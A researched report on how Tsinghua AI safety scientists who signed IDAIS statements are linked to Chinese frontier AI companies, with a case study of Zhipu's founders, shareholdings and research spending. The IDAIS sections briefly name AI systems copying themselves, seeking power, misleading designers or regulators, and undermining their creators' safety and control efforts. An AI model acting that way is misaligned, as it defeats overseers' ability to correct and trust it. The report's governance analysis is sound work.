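# Personnel and advisory ties between Chinese AI safety scientists and frontier AI companies

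## The scientists, the statements they signed and the companies

Several of the Chinese scientists who warn most openly about extreme AI risks hold posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and some of China's leading AI companies draw founders, staff or advisers from there. A professor who signs a statement asking developers to prove their systems safe may therefore know some of those developers as former students, business partners or fellow directors. These ties include company founding and ownership, board seats, advisory roles, joint laboratories and teaching.

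Most of the signatures come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023 and had reached its fifth session by April 2026. Four computer scientists convened the first one: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series, and according to IDAIS it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement that does not bind any company.

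### Three scientists at one university

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua's College of AI, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his given name.

Xue Lan studies public policy and governance. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the Chinese government, and is dean of Schwarzman College, the university's international master's programme.

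Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Beijing search company that also trains its own language models. He then became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), where he holds a chair in AI science.

The three also work together outside IDAIS. According to a 2024 account by Tsinghua's public policy school, Yao chairs the academic committee of the governance institute that Xue directs, and Zhang sits on the committee. The school was reporting on a paper that all three had co-written in the journal *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. All three also sit on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026),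 a research agenda.

Yao and Xue are also both leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The association is a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China.

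### What the IDAIS statements ask of developers

The signatories address governments more than companies. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents, lists the first three statements as applying mainly to government. Many of the demands on developers would also require new laws. Companies could meet a smaller number voluntarily, and these are the most useful for judging whether a tie has changed anything, because legal compulsion would not explain a company's decision to meet them.

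Tsinghua AIR dates the first meeting to 18–20 October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and notes that only some of the participants signed the statement. It was published on 31 October, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. IDAIS (2023) directly asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Its other proposals relied on governments. They should register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and require frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their information security and model safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk-management policies and their predictions of how their systems would behave. Before deploying a system, they would also have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross certain "red lines", and for the most advanced models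 they would have to do so during training as well. If a system did cross a red line, every copy would have to be shut down immediately.

**Beijing, March 2024.** The Oxford signatories had left the red lines undefined. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) there are five of them, and the signatories describe the list as incomplete:

- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
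- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood of crossing the other lines, or its ability to do so.

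The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. As at Oxford, the signatories asked both developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety. An outsider with a company's accounts could check this demand more easily than any other in the two statements.

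IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, signed in Venice in September 2024, replaced the one-third figure with a proposal for global research funds that should grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. It also added a procedure for developers. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be near a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but for those above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case before deployment, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already do. A safety case is a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For the most advanced systems, it should also cover the company's own incentives and lines of accountability.

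Developers would have to keep monitoring a model after release, and automatic checks would shut it down if it ran outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. Independent auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Under another proposal, states could give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers, and employers could not waive it.

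**Shanghai, July 2025.** *Special Edition* (2025), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists three calls from this meeting: safety assurance from frontier developers, verifiable global red lines, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Only the first is aimed directly at companies. The signatories wanted mandatory rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment, which is less exact than what was asked for in Venice. The description of the danger changed more. Concordia AI pointed out that earlier signatories had placed the risks largely in the future, whereas those in Shanghai wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's chief executive was one of the Shanghai signatories, so this comment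 comes from a participant.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with attacks people carry out using AI. The signatories expected non-state groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has more practical instructions for developers than the Oxford, Beijing or Venice texts.

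Developers and governments should agree on thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. A legal compact should back the thresholds, since the signatories did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone. Developers should give trusted defenders early access so they can fix weaknesses before others get the model. For the most capable models, developers should check users' identities and watch for misuse.

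On biology, the London signatories made separate recommendations for closed and open-weight models. They said a company that keeps its model on its own servers should train it more thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests, verify who gets access to sensitive abilities and monitor use. A company that publishes open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download and run, has fewer options because it cannot recall the weights. For these companies, the signatories mainly proposed filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They conceded that filtering is not a lasting solution by itself and asked developers to test how well it works at production scale. They also called delayed release particularly important for open weights. These recommendations apply directly to the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have all published open-weight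 models.

### The companies

Frontier companies train general-purpose models near the limit of current ability. Eight Chinese ones recur in discussions of the scientists' ties.

| Company | Founder and year | City | Main models | Shares, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Tsinghua colleagues, 2019 | Beijing | GLM | Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 2023 | Beijing | Kimi | private |
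| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 2023 | Hangzhou | DeepSeek | private |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 2023 | Shanghai | Step | private |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 2021 | Shanghai | MiniMax | Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | Jack Ma and partners, 1999 | Hangzhou | Qwen | New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming, 2012 | Beijing | Doubao | private |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng and partners, 1998 | Shenzhen | Hunyuan | Hong Kong |

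Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad, listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, and became Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent earn their money from shopping, video, games and advertising, and AI is one of their many businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that Liang also founded. AI models are the core business of the other four companies.

### Who signed, and how many came from companies

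IDAIS lists each signatory's employer or post beside their name, so signatories can be counted by affiliation for the four meetings from Oxford to Shanghai. The last column below counts only staff of Chinese frontier companies.

| Meeting | Yao | Xue | Zhang | All names | Company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | signed | not on list | signed | 19 | 0 |
| Beijing 2024 | signed | signed | signed | 24 | 2 |
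| Venice 2024 | signed | signed | sources conflict | 31 | 1 |
| Shanghai 2025 | signed | signed | signed | 32 | 1 |
| London 2026 | signed | unconfirmed | signed | no count | no count |

Zhang took part in the Venice meeting, but his name is missing from the list of Venice signatories on the IDAIS site. The profile page that the research group FAR.AI keeps for IDAIS lists him as a signatory. The two pages differ in the same way for Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, so an error in the IDAIS list is more likely than a refusal to sign. FAR.AI's page is also incomplete, since it lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as a Shanghai signatory but not Yao, Xue or Zhang. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed in London.

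The Oxford statement had no company signatories. Beijing had two, Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The only one in Venice was Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and the only one in Shanghai was Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. The lists also grew longer, so the company share fell from one name in 12 at Beijing to one in 32 at Shanghai.

Numbers this small can depend on who was free that week. Both company signatories in Beijing worked for Beijing companies, and the one in Shanghai came from a Shanghai company, so the meeting's location may explain as much as any change in industry attitudes. The counts also depend on which companies are considered frontier companies. Tian Tian, who runs the AI security firm RealAI, signed in both Beijing and Shanghai. Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo, signed in Beijing. Including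 these two men gives counts of zero, four, one and two, with Beijing still the highest.

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company with a signatory at more than one meeting, and no individual from any such company signed twice. Nobody on the four lists appears as an employee of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. This is weak evidence of those companies' views, since the organisers may never have invited them. American companies were hardly better represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, also signed in Shanghai.

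Some executives heard the proposals but signed nothing. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, who is not on the list of signatories. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials were enthusiastic but does not report how the executives reacted. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their statement to senior people from Chinese technology companies, but IDAIS does not name the people or their companies.

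## How a personal tie could change a company's decision

The executives who heard the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai could leave without changing anything. A scientist who sits on a company's board, owns part of it or once taught its founder has more chances to argue for a change. How much that helps depends on the kind of tie and on whether several steps succeed in turn.

### Seven kinds of tie

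A founder helped set up the company, a shareholder owns part of it, and a director sits on its board. An adviser gives advice but has no vote. A joint-laboratory partner runs research that a university and the company staff or fund together. A teacher taught or supervised someone who now works at the company, and a fellow alumnus went to the same university as someone there.

The table compares these ties by formal power, inside information, frequency of contact and what the company loses if the person leaves. It describes the usual case, but individual contracts can differ.

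| Tie | Formal power over decisions | Inside information | Contact | Loss if the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | None from the title; often a lot through shares or a management post | High while working there | Daily if employed | Technical leadership, staff loyalty, investors' confidence |
| Shareholder | Votes at general meetings, usually by size of holding | Published accounts; more for large early investors | A few times a year | Little, unless the holding is large |
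| Director | One vote on the board | Board papers | Regular meetings | A seat the company can refill, perhaps after awkward questions |
| Adviser | None | Whatever the company chooses to show | Anything from weekly to never | A respected name, sometimes real expertise |
| Joint-laboratory partner | A say over the laboratory's projects only | Research plans, sometimes data and models | Frequent among researchers, rare among leaders | Research, recruits, a university's goodwill |
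| Teacher | None | What the former student passes on | Intense during the degree, then irregular | A source of recruits and recommendations |
| Fellow alumnus | None | Gossip | Occasional | Almost nothing |

The people who have a vote are often not the ones who are close to the managers. An independent non-executive director may meet the managers only at board meetings, while a former doctoral supervisor with no vote may have the chief executive's private number. The last column matters most for people without a vote, because threatening to walk away is about the only pressure they can apply. One person can also have several ties, as does a founder who owns shares and holds a professorship.

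### News spreads more easily than costly behaviour

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) defined the strength of a tie as a combination of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and reciprocal services. He argued that weak ties matter most for spreading things widely. If A is close to both B and C, B and C will probably come to know each other too, so close friends tend to hear the same news from the same people. A link between two otherwise separate circles is therefore nearly always weak, and a rumour that passes only between close friends tends to stay within a few cliques.

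The IDAIS statements are public, and any executive can read them. A professor who barely knows anyone in the industry could still bring a company news of a safety norm, but a tie has to add something other than news to make a difference.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, accepted Granovetter's claim for things a person can pick up from a single contact, such as a cold or a football score. But they argued that people may wait to adopt a costly, risky or controversial behaviour until two or more of their contacts have adopted it. Hearing about it repeatedly from the same contact still counts as one source. In their models, a few long-distance links can spread such behaviour poorly, and spreading it requires "wide bridges", or many separate links between the same two groups.

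Holding back a finished model for testing fits their description of a costly behaviour. The delay hurts a company less if its rivals delay too. It looks more credible once another developer has tried it and survived, and a chief executive can defend it to investors more easily when it is normal practice. But in these models, the contacts who matter have adopted the behaviour themselves. A professor who recommends a delay has usually never delayed a product, so a rival's example might count for more than the professor's advice.

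Later modelling weakened the case against long ties. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) allowed for noise, where people occasionally adopt a behaviour before enough of their contacts have. With noise, long ties sped up the spread even of behaviours that need reinforcement. The paper recommended that anyone who wants a behaviour to spread create long ties rather than link people who already share a contact.

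Evidence from China suggests that close ties are more useful than weak ones for gaining influence. *Bringing strong ties back in* distinguished the information Chinese job-seekers received from the influence they exerted on the authorities who assigned jobs. Officials gave jobs to their contacts as favours, an unauthorised practice that required trust and obligation, and therefore strong ties. The finding applies only loosely here, because an official who does a friend a favour gives up much less than a company that misses a launch date. Still, it suggests that a list of acquaintances is a bad guide to who can get a decision changed.

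### The argument in five premises

Norm transmission means that a company changed a decision because a tie brought a safety norm to the people who decide. Anyone who claims that this happened needs five premises:

1. The scientist holds a norm stricter than the company's practice.
2. The tie reaches someone who makes the decision.
3. The scientist raises the norm with that person.
4. The decision changes.
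5. The decision would not have changed otherwise.

A scientist's signature on an IDAIS statement is weak evidence that they want a company to do more than it already does. Most IDAIS demands are addressed to governments, and a person can favour a law that binds every developer while thinking it foolish for one company to go first. The Venice text, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests making access to markets conditional on meeting global standards, which no company director can arrange. But a company could meet the demand to spend a third of its research budget on safety without waiting for governments. The London signatories also called current safeguards "far from adequate", in the text that Tsinghua AIR published, so they presumably think most developers fall short. It is harder to know whether one of them thinks so of a company run by a friend, and the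 scientist's own words or votes would be better evidence than a joint statement.

Even a strict scientist may not know the people who set release dates, because a professor's contacts are likely to be researchers. Granovetter cites a suggestion by the sociologist James Davis that the chance of something passing between two people rises with the number of friendly paths between them and falls with the length of those paths, though Granovetter adds that surprisingly little evidence exists for or against it. The path from a research laboratory to the top could be long at Alibaba or Tencent, but it may be one step at a young company built around a single family of models, where the founder who leads the research can also decide what to release. It is therefore much easier to assume that a scientist's contacts reach the decision-maker at a start-up than at a large company.

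A scientist who has access to a decision-maker may not use it. Board meetings and laboratory reviews have full agendas, and a professor who relies on the company for computing power or jobs for students has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The scientists did take their proposals to executives in Beijing and Shanghai, which shows that they are willing to raise the subject with companies. But they did so at organised events that an executive with no personal tie to any signatory could have attended, so this is not evidence that anyone raised it privately, through a tie.

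Research on organisations casts doubt on the fourth premise. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt programmes and procedures because they look proper, whether or not they help the work. When the adopted rules get in the way of efficiency, managers keep the formal structure, let daily practice drift away from it, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. An AI company could likewise publish a safety framework and name a committee without changing its release schedule. The best reply is that rules adopted for show sometimes begin to constrain the company, because outsiders can quote a published threshold back at it and staff hired for show may insist on doing the job. Until that happens, the company has changed only its documents, so a postponed release or a bigger testing budget is much better evidence of influence than a published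 framework.

Prominence may also make leaders cautious about going first. Granovetter describes Marshall Becker's study of public health programmes, in which well-connected people were the first to adopt programmes that seemed safe and uncontroversial, while marginal people were the first to adopt risky ones. Becker attributed this to well-connected people having more professional reputation to protect. If this holds for AI companies, the best-connected executives may be late to adopt an expensive norm.

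The last premise is the hardest to defend. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described in 1983 how organisations in the same field grow alike, and Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, illustrates their argument with an American public television station. The station depended on government money and could not upset its critics in Washington. Consultants recommended the same top-down structure that other broadcasters had. Organisations also copy competitors when they are unsure what to do, and employees carry professional habits from one employer to the next. A Chinese AI company faces all of these pressures. It might start testing for dangerous abilities because a ministry wants it to or a rival already does, in which case the professor on its advisory board would have made no difference. Shared directors once spread practices between American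 companies too, but Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, found that they no longer explain how practices spread.

It is hard to tell from statistics whether a personal tie changed a company's decision. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) identifies two nearly universal problems. The first is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. In the paper's example, two students become friends because both were recently injured, and their injuries also cause both to gain weight, so it looks as if one influenced the other. Similarly, a founder who already worries about AI risk may seek out a safety-minded adviser. The second problem is environmental confounding, which arises when people with a tie are also exposed to the same surroundings. The founder and adviser, for example, might both have just read the same government notice.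 Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers can separate influence from similarity only with strong assumptions about how the process works, or about how well the data capture people's traits.

Two studies partly answer this objection. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017), a study of how academics become entrepreneurs, argues that people choose an associate for the few traits that matter to the work and are then influenced by that person's other attitudes, which they did not choose. A student who chooses a supervisor for expertise in algorithms may also pick up the supervisor's opinions about catastrophic risk. *Social Influence in Career Choice* (Eesley and Wang) gives stronger evidence, because it studied an entrepreneurship class that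 assigned mentors to students at random. Students whose mentor was an entrepreneur were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. So mentors can change what people do, though these mentors affected whether students joined a young company, not whether they founded one. Tsinghua professors were not matched with AI companies at random, so the objection mostly stands for them.

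### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. One tie then succeeds with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. With six independent ties, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/32)⁶, or about 17%. Centola and Macy use the same formula for the chance of catching a disease after repeated exposure.

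The even odds are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Six ties would produce at least one success about 67% of the time if each step had a 70% chance of succeeding, but only about 1% of the time if each step had a 30% chance.

The assumption that the ties are independent is also weak. All six ties fail together if they belong to one scientist who does not hold the stricter norm, or if they all lead to one company that will not change its decision. The next table keeps the even odds and changes only which premises are true or false for all six ties at once.

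| Example | What the six ties have in common | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated scientists, six unrelated companies | Nothing | 17% |
| One scientist, six companies | Whether the scientist holds the norm | 16% |
| Six unrelated scientists, one company | Whether the company changes, and whether it would have anyway | 14% |
| Six like-minded colleagues, one company | Both of the above | 10% |
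| One relationship counted six times | Everything | 3% |

The expected number of successes is 6/32 in every row. Sharing bunches the successes together, so that several ties work or none do.

A shared university creates this kind of dependence even between different scientists' ties. Yao, Xue and Zhang work together at Tsinghua, so they have probably heard one another's views on risk many times. A policy change at Tsinghua could also make all three more outspoken or quieter at once. Treating their ties as independent would therefore overstate the odds that at least one of them changes a company's decision.

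However, shared views can help if a company acts only after hearing the norm from at least two people. The chance of success then falls from 14% to about 4% for six unrelated scientists with ties to one company, but it is about 6% for six like-minded colleagues, because when one of them holds the norm, the others do too. This assumes the executives treat two Tsinghua colleagues as separate sources, which they may not.

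### Hard cases

**A founder who signs but has no board seat** still has a tie, because founding a company is enough. The founder can't vote on the board but may still have considerable influence. They might run the research division, or have agreed with other shareholders to vote as one block, which lawyers call acting in concert. A list of directors would show neither. If the founder does make the decisions, the norm hardly has to pass through anyone else to affect those decisions. But its effect is harder to detect, because a founder who cared about safety from the start may have built the norm into the company, leaving no laxer period for comparison.

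**An adviser in name only** is harder to assess, because the appointment is real but there may be no relationship behind it. Granovetter classed "nodding" acquaintances as absent ties, along with the link between a customer and a newspaper seller. A published appointment counts as a documented tie, but it doesn't support the claim that the adviser reached anyone or raised anything. Meyer and Rowan's work suggests that a company might still want such an adviser because a famous name brings legitimacy at little cost. Meeting records, payments or a document that the adviser commented on would show that the role had some substance.

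A student who graduated before the teacher took up safety has a tie to the teacher but cannot have learned the norm in class. The founders of all eight companies had almost certainly finished studying by the time the first IDAIS statement came out. A teacher may have held safety views for years before signing anything, though, and lectures, papers or old course outlines might show this. Without such evidence, a claim that the teacher passed on the norm has to rest on contact after graduation, and the relevant tie is the continuing friendship or collaboration.

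### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Evidence that could establish it | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist's norm is stricter | Dated writing by the scientist, set against what the company does | Much of the company's practice is private |
| The tie reaches a decision-maker | Company filings, job titles, shareholder agreements | Private companies file little; informal access leaves no record |
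| The scientist raises the norm | Board minutes, emails, interviews with both sides | Minutes are confidential and memories are flattering |
| The decision changes | An earlier plan alongside the later one | Companies seldom publish plans they dropped |
| It would not have changed otherwise | Close timing, and similar companies without the tie | There are few companies, and they differ in many ways |

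Filings are the most dependable of these sources. For the listed companies, they can show who sits on the board and who the large shareholders are, but they rarely record a conversation about whether to release a model. For the private companies, outsiders depend more on press reports and what the companies choose to announce.

Interviews could fill some of the gap if the two sides gave their accounts separately. Scientists are inclined to overstate their influence and executives to understate it, so agreement between them would be informative. An executive who names a professor as the reason for an expensive delay is also more believable than one who thanks the same professor at a launch event.

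If a scientist signs a statement in April and a company adopts a new testing policy in May, the timing alone doesn't show that a personal tie led to the policy. The London statement responded to advances in AI-enabled cyberattacks that every developer could see, and a company with no tie to any signatory might have tightened its rules that same month. Granovetter complained that diffusion researchers relied on a similar inference and almost never retraced the path an innovation had taken from person to person. They usually inferred the path from when each person adopted the innovation and how many others had named that person as a contact.

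A comparison with companies that lack such ties helps with this, provided they answer to the same regulators and release similar models. Eight companies are too few to balance out differences in size, age and business model, so even a clear pattern could have other explanations. One well-documented decision could be better evidence. If an internal record showed a scientist asking for a specific test, and the company then postponed a release to run it, that would be strong evidence of norm transmission, even without statistics. An adviser's appointment followed by a published safety framework would be weak evidence, even if the dates fitted perfectly.

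## Founders who signed: the case of Zhipu

Two of Zhipu's founders have signed IDAIS statements, Zhang Peng in Beijing and Tang Jie in Venice. Both help decide what the company builds and sells, so neither needed a professor to bring a safety norm into it. If signatures change what companies do, the change should be easier to find at Zhipu than at almost any other Chinese company.

### Out of a Tsinghua laboratory

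The founders met at Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. According to Caixin's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Tang earned his doctorate there in 2006 and later focused on AMiner, an academic search platform that has served more than 30 million users. Zhang Peng joined the group after a master's degree in 2005. Liu Debing, who has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. The financial data firm Alpha Spread also lists Li Juanzi as a co-founder on its *Investor Relations* page.

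They set up the company on 11 June 2019 with RMB10 million of registered capital, divided like this:

| Shareholder | Stake at founding |
|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai, a partnership controlled by Liu | 49.38% |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% |
| CAS Star, a venture fund | 10.67% |
| Li Juanzi | 4.00% |
| Liu Debing, directly | 0.80% |
| Dr Xu, a fifth founder | 0.80% |
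| Zhang Peng | 0.40% |

These percentages reflect how Chinese universities transfer their research to companies. A 2015 revision of the law on transferring scientific results let public universities sell, license or invest their discoveries without prior government approval. When a university invests a discovery in a company in return for shares, at least half of those shares go to the people who did the work, unless they have agreed otherwise with the university. Under Tsinghua's rules, the inventors receive 70%.

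The five founders' direct stakes added up to 27.97%, and Huakong, a vehicle through which Tsinghua holds shares in companies built on its research, had 11.99%. Together they held about 40%, split almost exactly 70 to 30. Tsinghua most likely received this combined stake in exchange for technology, with the inventors' portion going mainly to Tang. Liu's partnership and the venture fund would then have supplied the cash. The technology probably came from AMiner and related work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of how people, papers and ideas connect, since Zhipu earned its first steady revenue from products of that kind.

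National rules issued in 2016 also let professors, with their university's consent, work part-time for a company that uses their research, or leave to start one and have their post held for up to three years. Heads of universities may take a cash reward but in principle no shares, while deans of ordinary departments may hold shares if the university discloses the arrangement. The rules therefore allowed Tang to own more than a fifth of a company and remain a professor.

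Zhipu acquired more outside technology in its first funding round, agreed in 2021. The company Innovation Zhiyuan contributed intellectual property valued at about RMB20 million and received 5% of Zhipu's shares. Zhiyuan is the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute whose Wudao project Zhipu had joined, so the technology probably came from there. IDAIS lists three current or former heads of BAAI as signatories: Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan. If the technology did come from BAAI, Zhipu built its early business on research from two institutions whose senior people later signed IDAIS statements.

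### Who controls the company

According to Caixin, Tang looks after technology, Zhang Peng sells it, and Liu, the chairman, handles capital. A filing by Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), as Zhipu was then called, shows that Liu, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi sat on the board in March 2026 and Tang did not.

Tang still belongs to the group that controls the company. The five founders with direct stakes, Liu's partnership and two vehicles that hold shares for employees have agreed to act in concert. Together they held 33.03% of the shares before the listing in January 2026. Zhipu then sold 37.4 million new shares, which reduced their stake to 30.22%. Under Hong Kong's rules, anyone with at least 30% of the votes is a controlling shareholder, so the group narrowly kept that status.

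They may since have lost it. In July 2026 Zhipu planned to sell more new shares, equal to 4.44% of those in existence, according to Public Technologies (2026), a service that summarises company filings. If investors bought them all and the founders bought none, the founders' block fell to about 29%. That would change little, because no other shareholder has nearly as large a stake. The largest outside investors before the listing were the venture firm Legend Capital, with 6.73%, and the delivery company Meituan, with 4.27%.

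Liu has the largest stake in the block. etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong market data page, puts it at 20.82% of the whole company on the day of the listing. That figure must include shares he controls through partnerships or is treated as holding, since he owned less than 1% directly at the start.

New share issues alone would have diluted Tang's personal stake from 21.97% to about 5% at the listing, assuming he has not bought, sold or received shares since 2019. On the same assumption, Li has about 0.9% and Zhang Peng about 0.1%, excluding anything Zhang holds through the employee vehicles. Zhang, the chief executive who signed in Beijing, therefore gets his power from his job and the agreement with the other founders rather than from his own shares.

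Tsinghua's stake has shrunk in the same way. Huakong's original shares would have come to just under 3% of the company at the listing, and the university may hold more through investment funds. Later, in late 2024, three funds set up by the Beijing city government or its districts invested a total of RMB1 billion for shares that made up about 4% of the company at the listing. These are ordinary minority holdings. Beijing's officials have far stronger means of influencing an AI company than 4% of the votes, and Tsinghua also has influence through its professors.

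### What they signed, and as whom

| Document | Signatory | How the list describes him |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng | Founder and CEO, Zhipu AI |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie | Chief Scientist, Zhipu AI; Professor of Computer Science, Tsinghua University |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Tang Jie | Founder, Z.ai, GLM, ChatGLM |

The third document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is a public appeal urging governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Tang among the initial signatories, near the heads of safety organisations such as FAR.AI and MIRI. Tang can at least partly decide what Zhipu releases, unlike many of the other company people on the list, who are researchers and engineers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

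In Venice he was listed as a company scientist and a professor, but the Global Call mentions only the company and two of its model families. Signatories often supply their own descriptions, so the change may mean little, though it does make it harder to argue that he was speaking purely as an academic. He signed the Global Call eight months after the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. That could have been a reason to stay away from an appeal with many American signatories.

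Zhang Peng and Tang signed different statements. Zhang Peng endorsed the five red lines, the developer's burden of proof, and spending a third of research budgets on safety. Tang was the only signatory from Zhipu to the Venice statement, which sets out a procedure with early-warning thresholds and safety cases. It would be fair to ask Zhang Peng about the safety budget and Tang about safety cases, but holding either man to the other's statement requires an extra assumption.

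### Whether a signature binds the company

The signatures do not legally bind Zhipu. A Chinese company is responsible for what its legal representative or an authorised agent does in its name. Zhang Peng and Tang signed in their own names, with their posts listed to identify them, and IDAIS describes the Venice text as a statement "signed by the scientists". Urging governments to require audits also does not commit a chief executive to hiring an auditor.

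On 3 September 2024, two days before the Venice meeting opened, Tang and Liu joined Zhipu in an agreement with an investor, Tianchuang Capital, for a convertible note of RMB130 million. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The agreement set the terms of conversion, and Zhipu issued the shares in May 2025. The Venice statement, which Tang also signed, has no counterparty or comparable terms, so no one can take him to court if Zhipu releases a model without a safety case.

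Tianchuang wanted Tang as a party to the note, alongside the chairman and the company, and four more note agreements in early 2025 followed the same pattern. Investors with hundreds of millions of yuan at stake evidently thought Tang's personal undertaking was worth having. This is better evidence of his standing in the company than any job title, and it weakens the objection that a founder without a board seat is only a figurehead.

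Zhipu itself joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed in Beijing. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but Zhipu might well have joined without his signature, because the British and South Korean governments had gathered most of the world's leading developers to make the same promises.

Even a founder who wanted to honour a statement in full would have needed his investors' agreement. Before the listing, Zhipu's investors approved its annual budget, so Zhang Peng could not have put a third of research spending into safety without their consent. The investors also had the right to make the company buy back their shares. They gave up that right just before Zhipu first applied to list, at the end of June 2025, on condition that it would return if the company failed to list within twelve months.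 Zhipu lost RMB2.4 billion in the first half of that year on revenue of RMB191 million. This was a bad time to delay a flagship model for extra testing, and in July the company released GLM-4.5 with open weights.

A chief executive can still take smaller steps without asking a venture fund, such as adding a test for dangerous abilities to the release checklist or giving security researchers a model two weeks early. If the signatures had an effect, it was more likely on decisions of this size, which outsiders seldom see.

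### What the demands would have cost

Meeting the Beijing demand about research budgets would have cost Zhipu RMB732 million in 2024, a third of the RMB2,195 million its accounts show it spent on research and development. The RMB732 million is more than twice the company's revenue that year and more than its whole research budget for 2023.

| Period | Research and development | One third | Revenue |
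|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RMB529 million | RMB176 million | RMB125 million |
| 2024 | RMB2,195 million | RMB732 million | RMB312 million |
| First half of 2025 | RMB1,595 million | RMB532 million | RMB191 million |

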